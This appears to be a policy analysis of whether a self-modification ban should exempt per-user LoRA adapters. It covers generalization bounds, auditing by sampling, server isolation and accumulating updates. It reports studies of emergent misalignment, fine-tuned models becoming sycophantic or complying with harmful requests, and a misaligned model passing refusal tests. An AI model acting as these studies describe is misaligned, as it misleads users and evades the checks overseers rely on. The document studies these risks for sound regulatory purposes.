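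Another way to look for existing ability is to give the base model several tries. Akgül and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues that base models solve more problems than their trained versions when both get many attempts. In Gernitis's project, training raised accuracy on a single try from 37.5 percent to about 52 percent, while the untrained model reached 53.5 percent with four tries. This test can overstate the base model's ability, however, because every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and a model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes hit the right one by luck.

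Some of the results may arise because the models had seen similar problems before. Morris and colleagues point to evidence that Qwen models had, during their original training. Thinking Machines Lab used Llama for its main reinforcement learning tests because Qwen's developers had trained their models on data that improves math, which makes it hard to tell what reinforcement learning adds. If a model has seen the problems before, a small adapter may only be helping it recall them. Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek responded weakly to TinyLoRA, which fits that explanation but would also be expected if Qwen had simply learned more mathematics.

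Some evidence suggests that adapters can do more than draw out existing ability. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a four-parameter adapter raised even greedy accuracy on GSM8K by 7.9 points, so it changed which answer the model ranked as most likely. The secrets planted in Tan and colleagues' experiment were certainly new to the model. An adapter with thousands or millions of parameters can add facts the base model lacked, but drawing out existing ability is a much better explanation for what a 26-byte adapter does.

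Whether an adapter adds a skill or brings out one the model already had matters less than it seems for a ban based on capability. Either way, a model that solves five competition problems where it used to solve one is more capable for its user. An ability that a 26-byte adapter can bring out would also surely meet the "easily be modified" wording in the sponsors' summary of S. 5493.

### What a small size guarantees

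An adapter's small size does guarantee one thing, a limit on the gap between how well the adapted model does on its training problems and how well it would do on new ones of the same kind.

A model's score on its training problems is usually too flattering, because training picked the adapter that did well on them. The fewer adapters there were to pick from, the less flattering the score can be. Consider first a single model, chosen before anyone saw the problems. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its score on m random problems exceeds its true accuracy by more than ε is at most e^(−2mε²). With 2^b possible models, the chance that even one of them has such a misleading score is at most 2^b times as large. Setting that chance to δ and solving for ε gives

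ε = √((b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

A 26-byte adapter has 208 bits. For 7,500 training problems and 95 percent confidence, b ln 2 is 144.2 and ln(1/0.05) is 3.0. Their sum divided by 15,000 is 0.0098, and the square root of that is 0.099, or about 10 percentage points. If the adapter scored 91 percent on its training problems, we could be 95 percent confident that its true accuracy on such problems was at least 81 percent. This holds however the provider searched for the adapter, even if it tried all 2²⁰⁸ possible adapters.

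A rank-1 adapter with 3 million parameters of 16 bits takes up 48 million bits. The same formula gives it a margin of 4,710 percentage points, which is useless because accuracy can't fall by more than 100. To get the margin down to 10 points, the provider would need about 1.7 billion training problems. With 7,500 problems, the formula guarantees nothing once an adapter reaches about 21,600 bits, or 1,350 parameters. A larger adapter may still do well on new problems, as the rank-1 adapters that Thinking Machines Lab tested did, but its size doesn't guarantee it.

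| Adapter | Bits | Problems or examples | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 numbers | 128 | 1,000 used in training | 21 points |
| 13 numbers | 208 | 1,000 used in training | 27 points |
| 13 numbers | 208 | 7,500 used in training | 10 points |
| Rank 1 on Llama-3.1-8B | 48 million | 7,500 used in training | 4,710 points |
| Any size | Any | 7,500 not used in training | 1.4 points |

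The first two rows are the relevant ones for per-user adapters, because one person seldom supplies more than a few thousand examples. Even an adapter of 16 bytes, the size of the personal part in Sui and colleagues' design, has a margin of 21 points with 1,000 examples. The last row covers testing on fresh problems that played no part in training. There is then only one model to consider, so the formula no longer includes the adapter's size. A regulator that can keep such problems secret gets a better guarantee from testing on them than from any size cap.

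Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, obtained useful guarantees of this kind for Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. Their formula also allows for adapters of different lengths and for randomness in the model's answers. They first trained an ordinary rank-64 adapter by reinforcement learning, then used it to train a much smaller one, a TinyLoRA with 3,984 numbers. During this second stage, the model with the small adapter wrote answers, and the model with the large adapter scored every token. They then rounded each of the small adapter's numbers to one of five values and compressed the result to between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, at most a kilobyte.

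They did this separately for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with between 439,000 and 2.5 million training problems in each. The small adapters kept 84 to 97 percent of the large ones' accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. In mathematics, the gap between measured and guaranteed accuracy was about 11 points for a 7,726-bit adapter and 456,285 training problems. Of those points, 2 were added because the team measured accuracy on a sample of 4,096 problems. An ordinary rank-1 adapter on the same model gave no useful guarantee, however coarsely they rounded it.

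Zhu and colleagues conclude that training gave the base model new capabilities that carry over to unseen problems. The guarantee supports the claim that they carry over, but not that they are new, because it covers only how often the adapted model is right. It would be the same whether the adapter added the ability or brought out one the base model already had.

The bit count is accurate only if everything outside the file was fixed beforehand. Zhu and colleagues count the random tables as zero bits because one seed, chosen in advance, generates them for every adapter. A provider that tried 1,000 seeds and kept the best would have to add 10 bits for that choice. Zhu and colleagues added 4 bits for choosing among ten ways of rounding.

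The base model must also be independent of the problems. If its developer had already trained it on them, the score could be too high for reasons unrelated to the adapter's size. Such training would undermine both the guarantee and the claim of new ability, and it is hard to rule out when the problems are public.

### Only for inputs like those tested

The guarantee holds for new inputs only if they come from the same source as the training problems. An adapter trained on word problems may have a certified accuracy of 81 percent on word problems, but that figure doesn't measure how the model answers medical questions or whether it still refuses requests it should refuse. The guarantee also covers only average accuracy. A model that fails badly on one input in 10,000 can be almost as accurate as one that never does, and an adapter could cause such a failure on a phrase that no training problem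 contains.

Zhu and colleagues tested their adapters on subjects they weren't trained on. The mathematics adapter improved the model in the other three subjects, with a guaranteed gain of as much as 26 points in general knowledge. The adapter trained on database queries had a guaranteed accuracy in mathematics 4 points below the base model's score. To get these figures, the team had to test each adapter on problems from the new subject. Those problems had played no part in choosing the adapter, so its size no longer entered the calculation.

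## How small adapters have changed a model's general conduct

An adapter trained on one person's emails or product reviews, which cover a tiny share of what people ask a model about, often leaves the rest of the model's behavior unchanged. But in several experiments, training on one narrow subject changed how a model answered questions about quite different ones, and a single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause this.

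### From risky financial advice to general questions

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, while models trained on matched control data did not. This effect is called emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues reproduced it the same year with a single rank-1 adapter and other narrow datasets, including bad medical advice and risky financial advice. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and tests whether the effect survives repeated retraining.

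They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion weights, with either a single rank-1 adapter or rank-32 adapters throughout the model. The training data was 6,000 questions about money, each with a risky answer and a safe one. Training had three phases. Some runs used the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again, and others went from safe to risky and back to safe.

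During training, the team repeatedly asked the model eight harmless general questions, 50 times each. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, scored each of the 400 answers from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, above 50 for coherence.

In both set-ups, the share of misaligned answers jumped soon after the model was first given risky financial advice. Just 40 safe examples brought it down sharply. A second round of risky advice did not bring the misalignment back, but this was largely because the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round misaligned the model again.

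Limiting adapters to rank 1 would not have prevented the effect. A rank-1 adapter on any one of this model's attention or feed-forward matrices has fewer than 20,000 parameters. But the experiment does not isolate rank, because the set-ups also differed in how many matrices they adapted and in the constant α, which was 256 for the rank-1 adapter and 64 for the others. Under the standard LoRA formula, the product BA was therefore multiplied by 256 in the rank-1 set-up and by 2 in the other.

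Earlier work suggests why one direction can be enough to change a model's general conduct. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a model's refusals depend on a single direction in its activations. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues found evidence that models misaligned by training on different datasets develop similar internal directions for misalignment. A rank-1 adapter adds one fixed direction to a layer's output, so it can push the model along such a direction whatever the question is about.

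Rao and colleagues could not tell when the model was becoming misaligned from how the adapter's weights moved during training. Turner and colleagues had reported that the adapter's path turned sharply as misalignment set in. Rao and colleagues looked for a similar turn by comparing the adapter's movement over the five steps before each point with its movement over the five steps after. They saw one spike, around step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers. Later phases had many peaks and troughs whether the model was getting better or worse.

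They conclude that the effect exists but is more brittle than earlier papers implied. Their evidence is also limited, since it comes from one model, one automated judge and mainly one dataset, which they chose because it had produced the strongest misalignment before. The experiments show that narrow data can change general conduct, but not how often ordinary personal data does so. Few people's emails resemble thousands of pieces of reckless advice, although the posts of somebody who sells dubious investment tips might.

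### Training that stays narrow

Developers who want a change to spread often find that it stays narrow. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes the current work of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models. The team finds that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's model, often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Anthropic, a leading developer, was trying to make those changes general, so a small adapter's limited capacity can't be the whole explanation when training has only narrow effects.

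Rao and colleagues also ran StrongREJECT, a standard test of whether a model complies with harmful requests, on their misaligned model and found no strong sign of misalignment. The model had started giving harmful answers to harmless questions, but its responses to harmful requests had changed little, so an assessor who tested only refusals would probably have passed it.

These results are consistent with emergent misalignment. A trait learned from one dataset can spread beyond the trained task while a trait learned from another does not, and nobody can yet reliably tell which will happen by reading the data. A provider would therefore be wrong to assume that an email adapter affects only emails, and a regulator would be wrong to assume that every adapter alters the model's character.

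### Harmless data and friendlier answers

Researchers have known since at least 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when nobody intends it. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that models trained on harmless answers written by people became considerably more harmful than models trained on their own answers to the same questions. This suggests that most of the damage comes from new content rather than the training process itself. A personal adapter is trained on new content because its purpose is to make the model write what it otherwise wouldn't.

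Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) ran the experiment closest to an ordinary style adapter in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*. They rewrote the chatbot replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping the content the same. They then trained five models on the result, using LoRA for the four open ones and OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-4o.

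The warmer models made more mistakes on all four tests of factual and medical questions. The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 percent, and the warmer models' rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. When the question included a false belief from the user, such as a guess that London is the capital of France, the gap was 11 points. When the user also expressed an emotion, it was about 12 points.

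Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. They trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, so training alone did not cause the errors. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed. Instructing a model to be warm also caused errors, but fewer and less consistently than training did.

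Models do not always keep refusing harmful requests after this kind of training. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on generic warmth complied with harmful requests in a friendly tone. When the training data was built around less agreeable characters, the model stayed warm and still refused. The two studies used different data, and together they suggest that a provider can't tell how a style will affect refusals just from knowing that it is friendly.

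The warmth experiments trained models on a general style, not on any one user's history. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a separate reward model for each user. Reward models score answers instead of writing them, but a provider could use one to train a user's adapter by reinforcement learning. With two sets of simulated users, the personalized reward models did up to 20 percent worse at recognizing safe answers and sound reasoning. With five real people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, their performance stayed about the same.

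This may be less reassuring than it sounds, because the five annotators mostly agreed with one another. A majority vote matched each one's choices 81 to 87 percent of the time, so there was little personal taste to learn. In one of the simulated sets, where users were designed to want opposite things, the majority matched each user only 51 to 59 percent of the time. The side effects appeared where personalization required the largest changes. If adapters behave the same way, people with the most unusual preferences would gain the most from a personal adapter and also face the most risk from it.

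### The same effects from text

More researchers have studied personalization through text than through adapters, and their work gives some idea of what to look for in adapters. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with 3,298 messages from simulated users, each containing a claim that called for some correction or caution. The models wrongly agreed 7 percentage points more often when a one-paragraph profile of the user was placed just before the message. A profile of somebody else made little difference.

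All 14 models got worse, but the amount varied widely. Claude 4.6 Opus worsened by 0.3 points and GPT-4o mini by 21.4. Tests of personalization on one base model are therefore a poor guide to its effects on another.

Other studies found weaker or more mixed effects on agreement. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), users stated wrong answers to exam questions. Personalization did not significantly change how often eight of nine models agreed with them on philosophy questions, or seven of nine on law questions. It made models more emotionally validating in open-ended conversation. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that stored user profiles were associated with more agreement in some models but not in Llama 4 Scout.

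Harmless memories can affect safety as well. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), agents with ordinary memories of their users were easier to talk into harmful behavior in most categories. The effect was larger in agents that stored detailed episodes than in those that stored abstract summaries. This finding may not apply directly to adapters, which don't store episodes as text. Still, it is a reason to test adapters trained on detailed histories separately from those trained on a few general preferences.

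### Forgetting

Training can also make a model worse at things it used to do well, which researchers call forgetting. Ibrahim and colleagues found little of it in most of their models. The exception was Llama-8B, the smallest. After warmth training, its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 8.6 points, though its grade-school mathematics held up.

A low-rank adapter's strength can affect how well a model keeps its other abilities, even though the adapter changes each matrix in far fewer directions than full fine-tuning can. Capping that strength reduced forgetting in Wang and colleagues' tests on image models.

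An adapter has an advantage over full fine-tuning because unloading it restores the abilities the model lost. After full fine-tuning, the provider needs a copy of the old weights to restore them. While the adapter is loaded, though, the user lacks those abilities just as they would after full fine-tuning.

Merging an adapter into the base model removes some of the advantage of being able to unload it. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) merged a misaligned adapter into the base model and then trained a fresh adapter on good data to correct it. Unloading that second adapter would restore the misaligned model, not the original.

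### What an assessor can learn from a sample

Testing the base model alone can't reveal these changes, so the assessor has to load an adapter first and choose the test prompts carefully. Refusal tests missed the misalignment that Rao and colleagues produced, and standard tests of knowledge and mathematics mostly missed the errors that came with warmth. Useful prompts would include ordinary requests for advice, false beliefs stated by the user, and messages from upset users.

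No regulator will run a long test on each of a million adapters, but one could test a random sample. Suppose an assessor tests n randomly chosen adapters and none fails. If a share p of all the adapters would fail, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the largest failing share that is still plausible. The last column below assumes 400 answers per adapter, as in the experiment on financial advice.

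| Adapters tested, none failing | Largest share that could still fail (95% confidence) | Out of a million adapters | Answers to generate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 | 12,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 120,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.2 million |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 12 million |

A provider with a million users can feasibly generate 12 million answers, but grading them is harder. The automated grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built agreed with the majority of human judges on 92 percent of 299 examples, which is good for this kind of work. But a grader that misjudges one answer in 12 will flag some answers from nearly every adapter, so an adapter that misbehaves occasionally will be hard to identify. Lindsey also warns that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

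The calculation also assumes that the sample is random and that the adapters don't change afterwards. If the provider retrains them every week, last month's sample covers adapters that no longer exist. A random sample contains few unusual users, whose adapters may carry the most risk, so an assessor should test more of these users' adapters.

The assessor can't safely rely instead on the overlap that Sui and colleagues found between users' adapters. Some of that overlap has little to do with users, since directions from random groupings of the same size also captured a good deal, though 14 to 21 percentage points less than directions from genuine users. More importantly, similar weights don't guarantee similar behavior. Part of each adapter lies outside the shared directions, and a single direction was enough to cause emergent misalignment.

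Screening every adapter by its weights would take less computation than running each one. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* describes a classifier that perfectly separated altered adapters from ordinary ones when they came from a training method included in the classifier's training data. When the altered adapters came from a different method, it rated all of them healthier than any altered adapter from the method it was trained on. The study covered 38 adapters on one small model. Such screening could help a provider that makes all its adapters the same way, but it would be a poor check on adapters that customers upload.

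How far a trait will spread may also be predictable. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) trains models to be sycophantic about medical advice and fits an approximately linear relation, on a transformed scale, between their sycophancy in that domain and in four others. If relations like this hold for per-user adapters, an assessor could measure a trait in the domain where the training data is concentrated and estimate it in others, but would have no estimate for traits that nobody had thought to measure.

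An assessor can also test the training pipeline before any real user's data goes through it. The provider would train adapters for a few hundred invented users, including a conspiracy theorist, a grieving widower and a reckless investor, and the assessor would test every adapter. This would find problems that a random sample of real users could easily miss, although it wouldn't measure how common those problems are.

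## The argument for exempting per-user adapters

Someone who wants a safe harbor for per-user adapters can accept that an adapter changes a model, and that even a tiny one can change it a lot. The case for an exemption depends instead on how providers make, store and load adapters:

1. The base model that the regulator assessed remains available, unchanged.
2. Removing an adapter restores that model.
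3. Each adapter affects only one user.
4. People, not the model, decide when to train an adapter and on what data.
5. Personalization has real benefits, and a ban would forfeit them.

A self-modification ban is meant to prevent changes that an AI system makes to itself, that affect all its users, and that nobody can undo. If the premises are true, per-user adapters have none of these features, so a ban should exempt them.

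The first two premises hold by design if the provider leaves adapters unmerged. The third and fourth depend on how the provider runs the service, and the fifth is much truer for some users than for others. The argument also omits the danger that a user with an adapter may be using a model nobody has tested, which regulators' assessments are meant to prevent.

### Removing an adapter

An unmerged adapter never alters the approved file, so premise 1 only requires the provider to keep that file. The provider has to keep it for as long as anyone uses the adapters, because an adapter fits only the base it was made for. *MinT* (Mind Lab, 2026) describes a system that trains and serves very large numbers of adapters and checks that each one matches the base before loading it. A provider that switches to a newer base has to retrain every adapter, and the old assessment covers neither the new base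 nor the new adapters.

Merging weakens premise 2, because rounding can prevent an exact reversal. Adding 0.003 to a BF16 weight of 1 leaves it at 1, but subtracting 0.003 afterwards changes it to about 0.996. To undo a merge reliably, the provider has to reload the approved file.

Some storage methods also make removal harder. A provider can save memory by compressing many users' adapters into a shared set of directions plus a small remainder for each user. *Pin Once, Swap Light* (2026) points out that the shared part comes from private adapters and the provider has to recompute it whenever a user joins or leaves. Until then, deleting one user's remainder leaves a trace of that user in the shared part. The paper's method avoids this by training the shared part only on public data.

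A provider may want to restore last week's version of a user's adapter instead of removing the adapter altogether. Mind Lab's system allows this because it saves each update as a separate, fixed revision and records which base it belongs to. The serving program vLLM lets a provider replace an adapter under the same name. A provider that does this without keeping the old file can't restore it, or work out later which version gave a user bad advice.

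Unloading an adapter doesn't undo what the model did while it was loaded. Suppose an assistant with a faulty adapter sends 40 emails a day, and nobody notices for ten days. The provider can restore the base model in seconds, but 400 emails have already gone out, and some may have promised refunds or revealed a client's details. Any notes the assistant saved during that time are still in its memory file, where the restored model will read them. If the provider then trains a new adapter on the user's recent mail, the training data will include emails the faulty model wrote.

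Somebody also has to notice the fault, and the user may be the last to notice. The models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warm agreed more often with users' false beliefs. Few people would report that as a malfunction. Developers may not notice either. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* says that most well-intentioned developers probably don't know when fine-tuning has made their model less safe.

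### Keeping adapters apart on a shared server

Different users' requests go through the base model's matrices together, which the research group LMSYS (2023) recommended for efficiency. Premise 3 therefore depends on software that pairs each request with the right adapter and never gives one user's stored results to another.

In vLLM, the adapter's name goes in the request field that normally holds the model's name, so the provider has to check that the sender is entitled to use that adapter. Each adapter also needs a unique ID number, but vLLM doesn't enforce this, according to its code documentation. By default, the server doesn't reload an adapter already in memory. If two users' adapters had the same number, the second user could therefore get answers shaped by the first user's adapter.

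vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* warns providers not to load adapters into a running production server unless the environment is isolated and fully trusted. They can instead list the adapters when the server starts, but that is hardly practical for a service that retrains a million of them every week. Such a service has to build the trusted environment itself.

A server can also mix up users' data in the key-value cache, because it reuses stored results when another prompt begins with the same text. Those results differ between adapters. vLLM's *prefix caching* explains that the server therefore labels each stored block with the adapter's ID, and that a provider can add a separate value for each customer to keep their caches apart. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a review of how companies serve models, cites recent research in which shared caches leaked other customers' prompts.

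Arithmetic errors can also break the separation between users. In August 2026, security databases published a flaw in vLLM that could give one user part or all of the answer meant for another user in the same batch. NVD's *CVE-2026-73558 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, traces the flaw to an integer overflow, in which a program computes a number too large for the space set aside for it. OSV's *CVE-2026-73558* (2026) rates the severity as medium, 5.3 out of 10, and version 0.27.0 fixed the flaw. The flaw was in ordinary batching, so it exposed users whether or not they had adapters.

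Even when one user's adapter doesn't change another user's answers, loading it can delay them because the users share hardware. In one of Mind Lab's tests, the server loaded 16 new adapters while answering requests for 32 others. For users of the older adapters, the 95th-percentile wait for the first token rose from 0.5 to 20.8 seconds. Mind Lab addresses this by loading each new adapter in the background and sending it requests only once it is ready.

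Hardware can enforce stricter separation. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a service that runs the model and a private adapter inside a protected virtual machine. Each instance serves one adapter, and the paper leaves sharing a base model among several owners to future work. To test such sharing, it proposes alternating between different owners' adapters and checking which one produced each output. An inspector could run a simple version of this test by training a thousand adapters to answer the same question, each with its own code word, then sending the requests in mixed batches and counting the answers that contain the wrong word.

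Keeping each user's adapter on their own phone separates users better than any shared server can. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) describes training adapters and running them entirely on an iPhone 17 Pro, so nobody else's request goes through the same processor. But keeping adapters on the phone also makes oversight harder, since a provider can't test an adapter it never receives.

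### People other than the user

Keeping adapters separate on the server only determines whose requests each one helps answer. An assistant that can send email, make payments or change code also affects the people who receive the email, are owed the money or run the code. A faulty adapter could make an assistant pay an invoice twice, or remove a security check from a library that thousands of companies use, even if the adapter's own user is not harmed.

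An unadapted assistant with the same access can make these mistakes too, but the regulator could have tested that assistant. A safe harbor could require the provider to keep limits on payments, recipients and code changes in software outside the model, where the adapter can't alter them. It could also exempt an adapter only if a person reviews the assistant's drafts before they take effect.

Premise 3 is false for many business adapters. If a bank trains one adapter on its records for a customer-service chatbot, the provider has one customer, but the adapter affects everyone who uses the chatbot.

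### Who approves an update

In an ordinary service, people choose the training program, the data it may use and the schedule, so premise 4 is true in that sense. They approve this procedure once, and it then trains adapters on histories that none of them has read.

Approving each update would take far more work. If reviewers spent one minute on each of ten million weekly updates, they would need about 167,000 hours a week, which is more than 4,000 full-time jobs. They would learn almost nothing in that minute, because each update is a file that contains only numbers.

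Approving the procedure gives less assurance than it seems to. A provider might screen the training data for harmful text, but earlier studies cited in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) found that training on just 100 harmless examples, which such a screen won't catch, can severely weaken a model's safety. The provider might also test a batch of adapters beforehand. But *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports surprisingly large differences in safety scores after apparently trivial changes to the training set-up, so the test results may no longer apply once an engineer adjusts a setting.

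The problem can also return with every round of training. *SafeGene* (2026) deals with customized models that providers update repeatedly, including with data from users' interactions. It proposes a reusable safety adapter to repair these models after fine-tuning. In the paper's experiments, the adapter made attacks succeed much less often and preserved the accuracy gained from fine-tuning.

A provider could also approve a procedure that tests every update. Mind Lab already holds back a new adapter until the server has loaded it, and a provider could use the same step to hold the adapter back until it passes a short set of behavioral tests. People would choose the tests and the pass mark without looking at each adapter.

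Premise 4 is false if an agent can start training runs itself, for example through an account on a fine-tuning service. It can also become less true over time. As an assistant drafts more of a user's mail, the model ends up supplying much of the history it is trained on. A provider could limit this by training only on messages the user wrote or substantially edited.

Lawfare warns that models that keep learning after release may also make it less clear who is responsible for the result, and may weaken the link between expertise in AI and control over it. With a per-user adapter, the user controls most of the data without knowing how training works, while the provider understands the training but may never look at the data.

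### What a ban would forfeit

The smartphone study gives a fairly precise idea of what people would lose. It tested a model with 3 billion weights on the public benchmark that Sui and colleagues used. The baseline already included an adapter trained on the task for all users and one past record in the prompt. Adding a per-user adapter raised accuracy on movie tags from 36.1 to 48.8 percent. When the researchers trained each adapter on somebody else's history instead, accuracy rose by only 1.2 points, so most of the gain came from the user's own data.

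But the 12.7-point gain is an average over all questions, and people with long histories asked more of them. If every user counts equally, the average gain was 3.0 points. In the version run on the phone, the eight users with at least 100 records gained 17 points on average, while groups with shorter histories gained between 0 and 4. On news categories and headlines, the other two tasks with many questions per user, the gain over all questions was less than a point.

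Putting more of the user's history in the prompt gives some of the same benefit without a private adapter. In a separate test in the same study, adding four past records to the shared adapter's prompt raised scores by 2 to 10 points on six tasks. On the seventh, deciding which of two papers a scholar had cited, it raised accuracy from 53.6 to 71.6 percent. Sui and colleagues found that private adapters beat retrieved history on five of six tasks, though the margin was negligible on one of those five.

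Premise 5 is therefore true, but on tasks like these, most people would lose little under a ban. People with long histories and unusual tastes would lose more. A ban would also prevent the kind of personalization that keeps a user's history on their own phone. Training on the phone took a median of three minutes per user, and training on a history of 405 records used about half a battery charge.

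The essayist Gwern expects much larger benefits. In *guardian angel*, Gwern proposes training a model to imitate one person's work at a higher quality, and argues that prompting a model with frozen weights won't produce anything as useful. Gwern also expects it to be more secure, because a model trained to serve one person would disregard instructions that a stranger had hidden in an email. If that is right, an adapter could protect other people as well as its user. But this is a prediction, and harmless training has weakened safety in some experiments, which is a reason to test the prediction before relying on it.

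### Ten million adapters

Suppose a provider has ten million adapters and one in 100,000 has a serious fault, such as encouraging its user to stop taking prescribed medicine. A hundred people then have a faulty model. If the provider tests 3,000 adapters chosen at random, the sample has only about a 3 percent chance of including a faulty one. The provider would have to test about 300,000 for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, and would still miss most of the others.

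Real audits can be much smaller. Mind Lab built a million adapters and audited 256. At the fault rate above, about one in 400 random audits of that size would include a faulty adapter.

People who favor an exemption can reply that faults confined to single users are easier to contain than one fault in a shared model. Suppose each update to a shared model also had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious fault. The expected number of people affected would be the same:

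10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100.

With adapters, every round of updates would affect about a hundred people. Nearly every round would affect nobody with the shared model, but one in 100,000 would affect all ten million. For bad advice, the totals are equal in the long run, because one person's harm doesn't make another's worse. The reply is strongest for harms that do make each other worse. If millions of agents delete files or sell shares on the same morning, the combined damage can be much greater than if the same errors happened one at a time.

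However, a provider can test a shared model far more thoroughly, because one set of tests covers everyone. Its real fault rate should therefore be lower. People also tend to notice a fault quickly when it affects ten million of them, while a person with a faulty adapter may never compare answers with anybody. The reply also depends on faults coming from individual users' data. An error in the training program could put the same fault into all ten million adapters at once, although testing even a small sample would probably reveal it.

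Defenders of adapters have a better answer, which is that adapters are easy to remove. Suppose the provider runs a short automated test on every adapter, and the test wrongly flags one healthy adapter in 1,000. It would flag about 10,000 adapters, of which at most 100 would be faulty. That many false alarms would make most safety tests useless, but here the provider can unload every flagged adapter immediately. Those users would lose a little personalization and get the approved model until someone had examined their adapters more closely. The test would still miss some faults, especially those that appear only on unusual requests.

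### Compared with retraining and text memory

A provider that can't use adapters can still personalize with saved text, or retrain the shared model on data from many users if the law allows it.

| | Unmerged per-user adapter | Retraining the shared model | Text memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | Unload one file, and that user gets the approved model | Reload the old weights, if the provider kept them, and every user loses the update | Delete a sentence or the whole file |
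| Separation | Depends on the server using the right adapter | None, since every user gets the change | Depends on the server using the right text |
| Inspection | Load and test each adapter | Test one model for everyone | Read the text, then test the model with it loaded |

Text memory is at least as easy to undo and inspect as an adapter, and it separates users at least as well. Anyone who accepts the first four premises as reasons to exempt adapters should therefore exempt ordinary text memory too. An adapter is easier to undo than full retraining and keeps each user's changes separate, but ten million adapters are much harder to inspect than one model.

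If a ban treated adapters and full retraining alike, a provider would have no legal reason to prefer adapters, which are easy to remove. It might instead train the shared model on everyone's data and seek a single approval. Removing one person's influence would then be difficult. The model in use would also no longer be the approved version, so the safety evaluation could stop being valid. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes this problem. Unmerged adapters leave the base model unchanged, so its evaluation remains valid for everyone who uses it alone, and the provider can return any other user to it at once.

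## Whether a series of adapters can amount to self-improvement

An exemption that considers adapters one at a time leaves open what happens when they add up. Its critics could argue as follows:

1. Each update is small enough to be exempt.
2. Updates can accumulate.
3. An adapted model can help produce its next update.
4. A system could therefore improve itself substantially without any single prohibited step.

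Whether the first premise is true depends on the wording of the exemption. Researchers have built systems that make the second and third true. But the conclusion also requires the updates to keep improving the model, and in several experiments a series of updates made the model worse.

### How small updates add up

If a provider merges k updates of rank r into a matrix, the total change can have rank up to kr. With one rank-8 merge an hour, the total change to a matrix of width 4,096 can reach full rank after 4,096 / 8 = 512 merges, or about 21 days, at which point the rank limit on each update no longer restricts the total. A norm cap on each update only slows the accumulation, because 512 updates of norm 0.01 can add up to a change of norm 5.12.

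An ordinary per-user service doesn't accumulate rank in this way. If a provider retrains a user's rank-8 adapter every week and discards the old one, the difference from the base model still has rank 8 after ten years. To accumulate updates, the provider has to merge each adapter into the model or load it alongside all the earlier ones. Merging changes the hash of the file that the server runs. Loading the adapters together doesn't, but 512 adapters for one matrix have twice as many parameters as the matrix. A rule could catch both methods by limiting the total change since the last approved version instead of the size of the latest update.

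In *ReLoRA*, Lialin, Muckatira and colleagues (2023) used repeated merging to train language models almost from scratch. They first trained all the weights normally, then froze them, attached rank-128 adapters, merged these after several thousand steps and started new ones. Their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, reached a perplexity of 17.27 (a measure of prediction error; lower is better). Ordinary training reached 16.83, and training a single adapter without merging and restarting it reached 18.23. The ordinary phase took up a third of the training. Merging much more often, about every 100 steps, gave slightly worse results.

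Accumulated updates do not always reach a higher rank in practice. In *Investigating ReLoRA*, Weiss, Africa and colleagues (2025) tried the method on models with 11 and 66 million weights, without the usual initial phase of ordinary training. The models did worse than ordinarily trained ones, especially at the larger size, and their weights had a lower effective rank. Both teams trained on ordinary text, so their results are about whether a series of small updates can replace full training, not whether a model can improve itself.

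A provider could also merge far more often than once an hour. Baseten's *Write small, learn forever* (2025) sketches a system in which users' interactions train rank-1 adapters on the same processors that answer requests. Every few seconds, or when traffic dips, a spare copy of the model merges the latest update, goes through a quick test and takes over the traffic. At one merge every five seconds, 4,096 rank-1 updates would take less than six hours. The company presents this as a design its researchers imagined, not a service it runs. It also doubts that LoRA is the right tool, because models still forget and merged adapters can no longer be swapped between customers.

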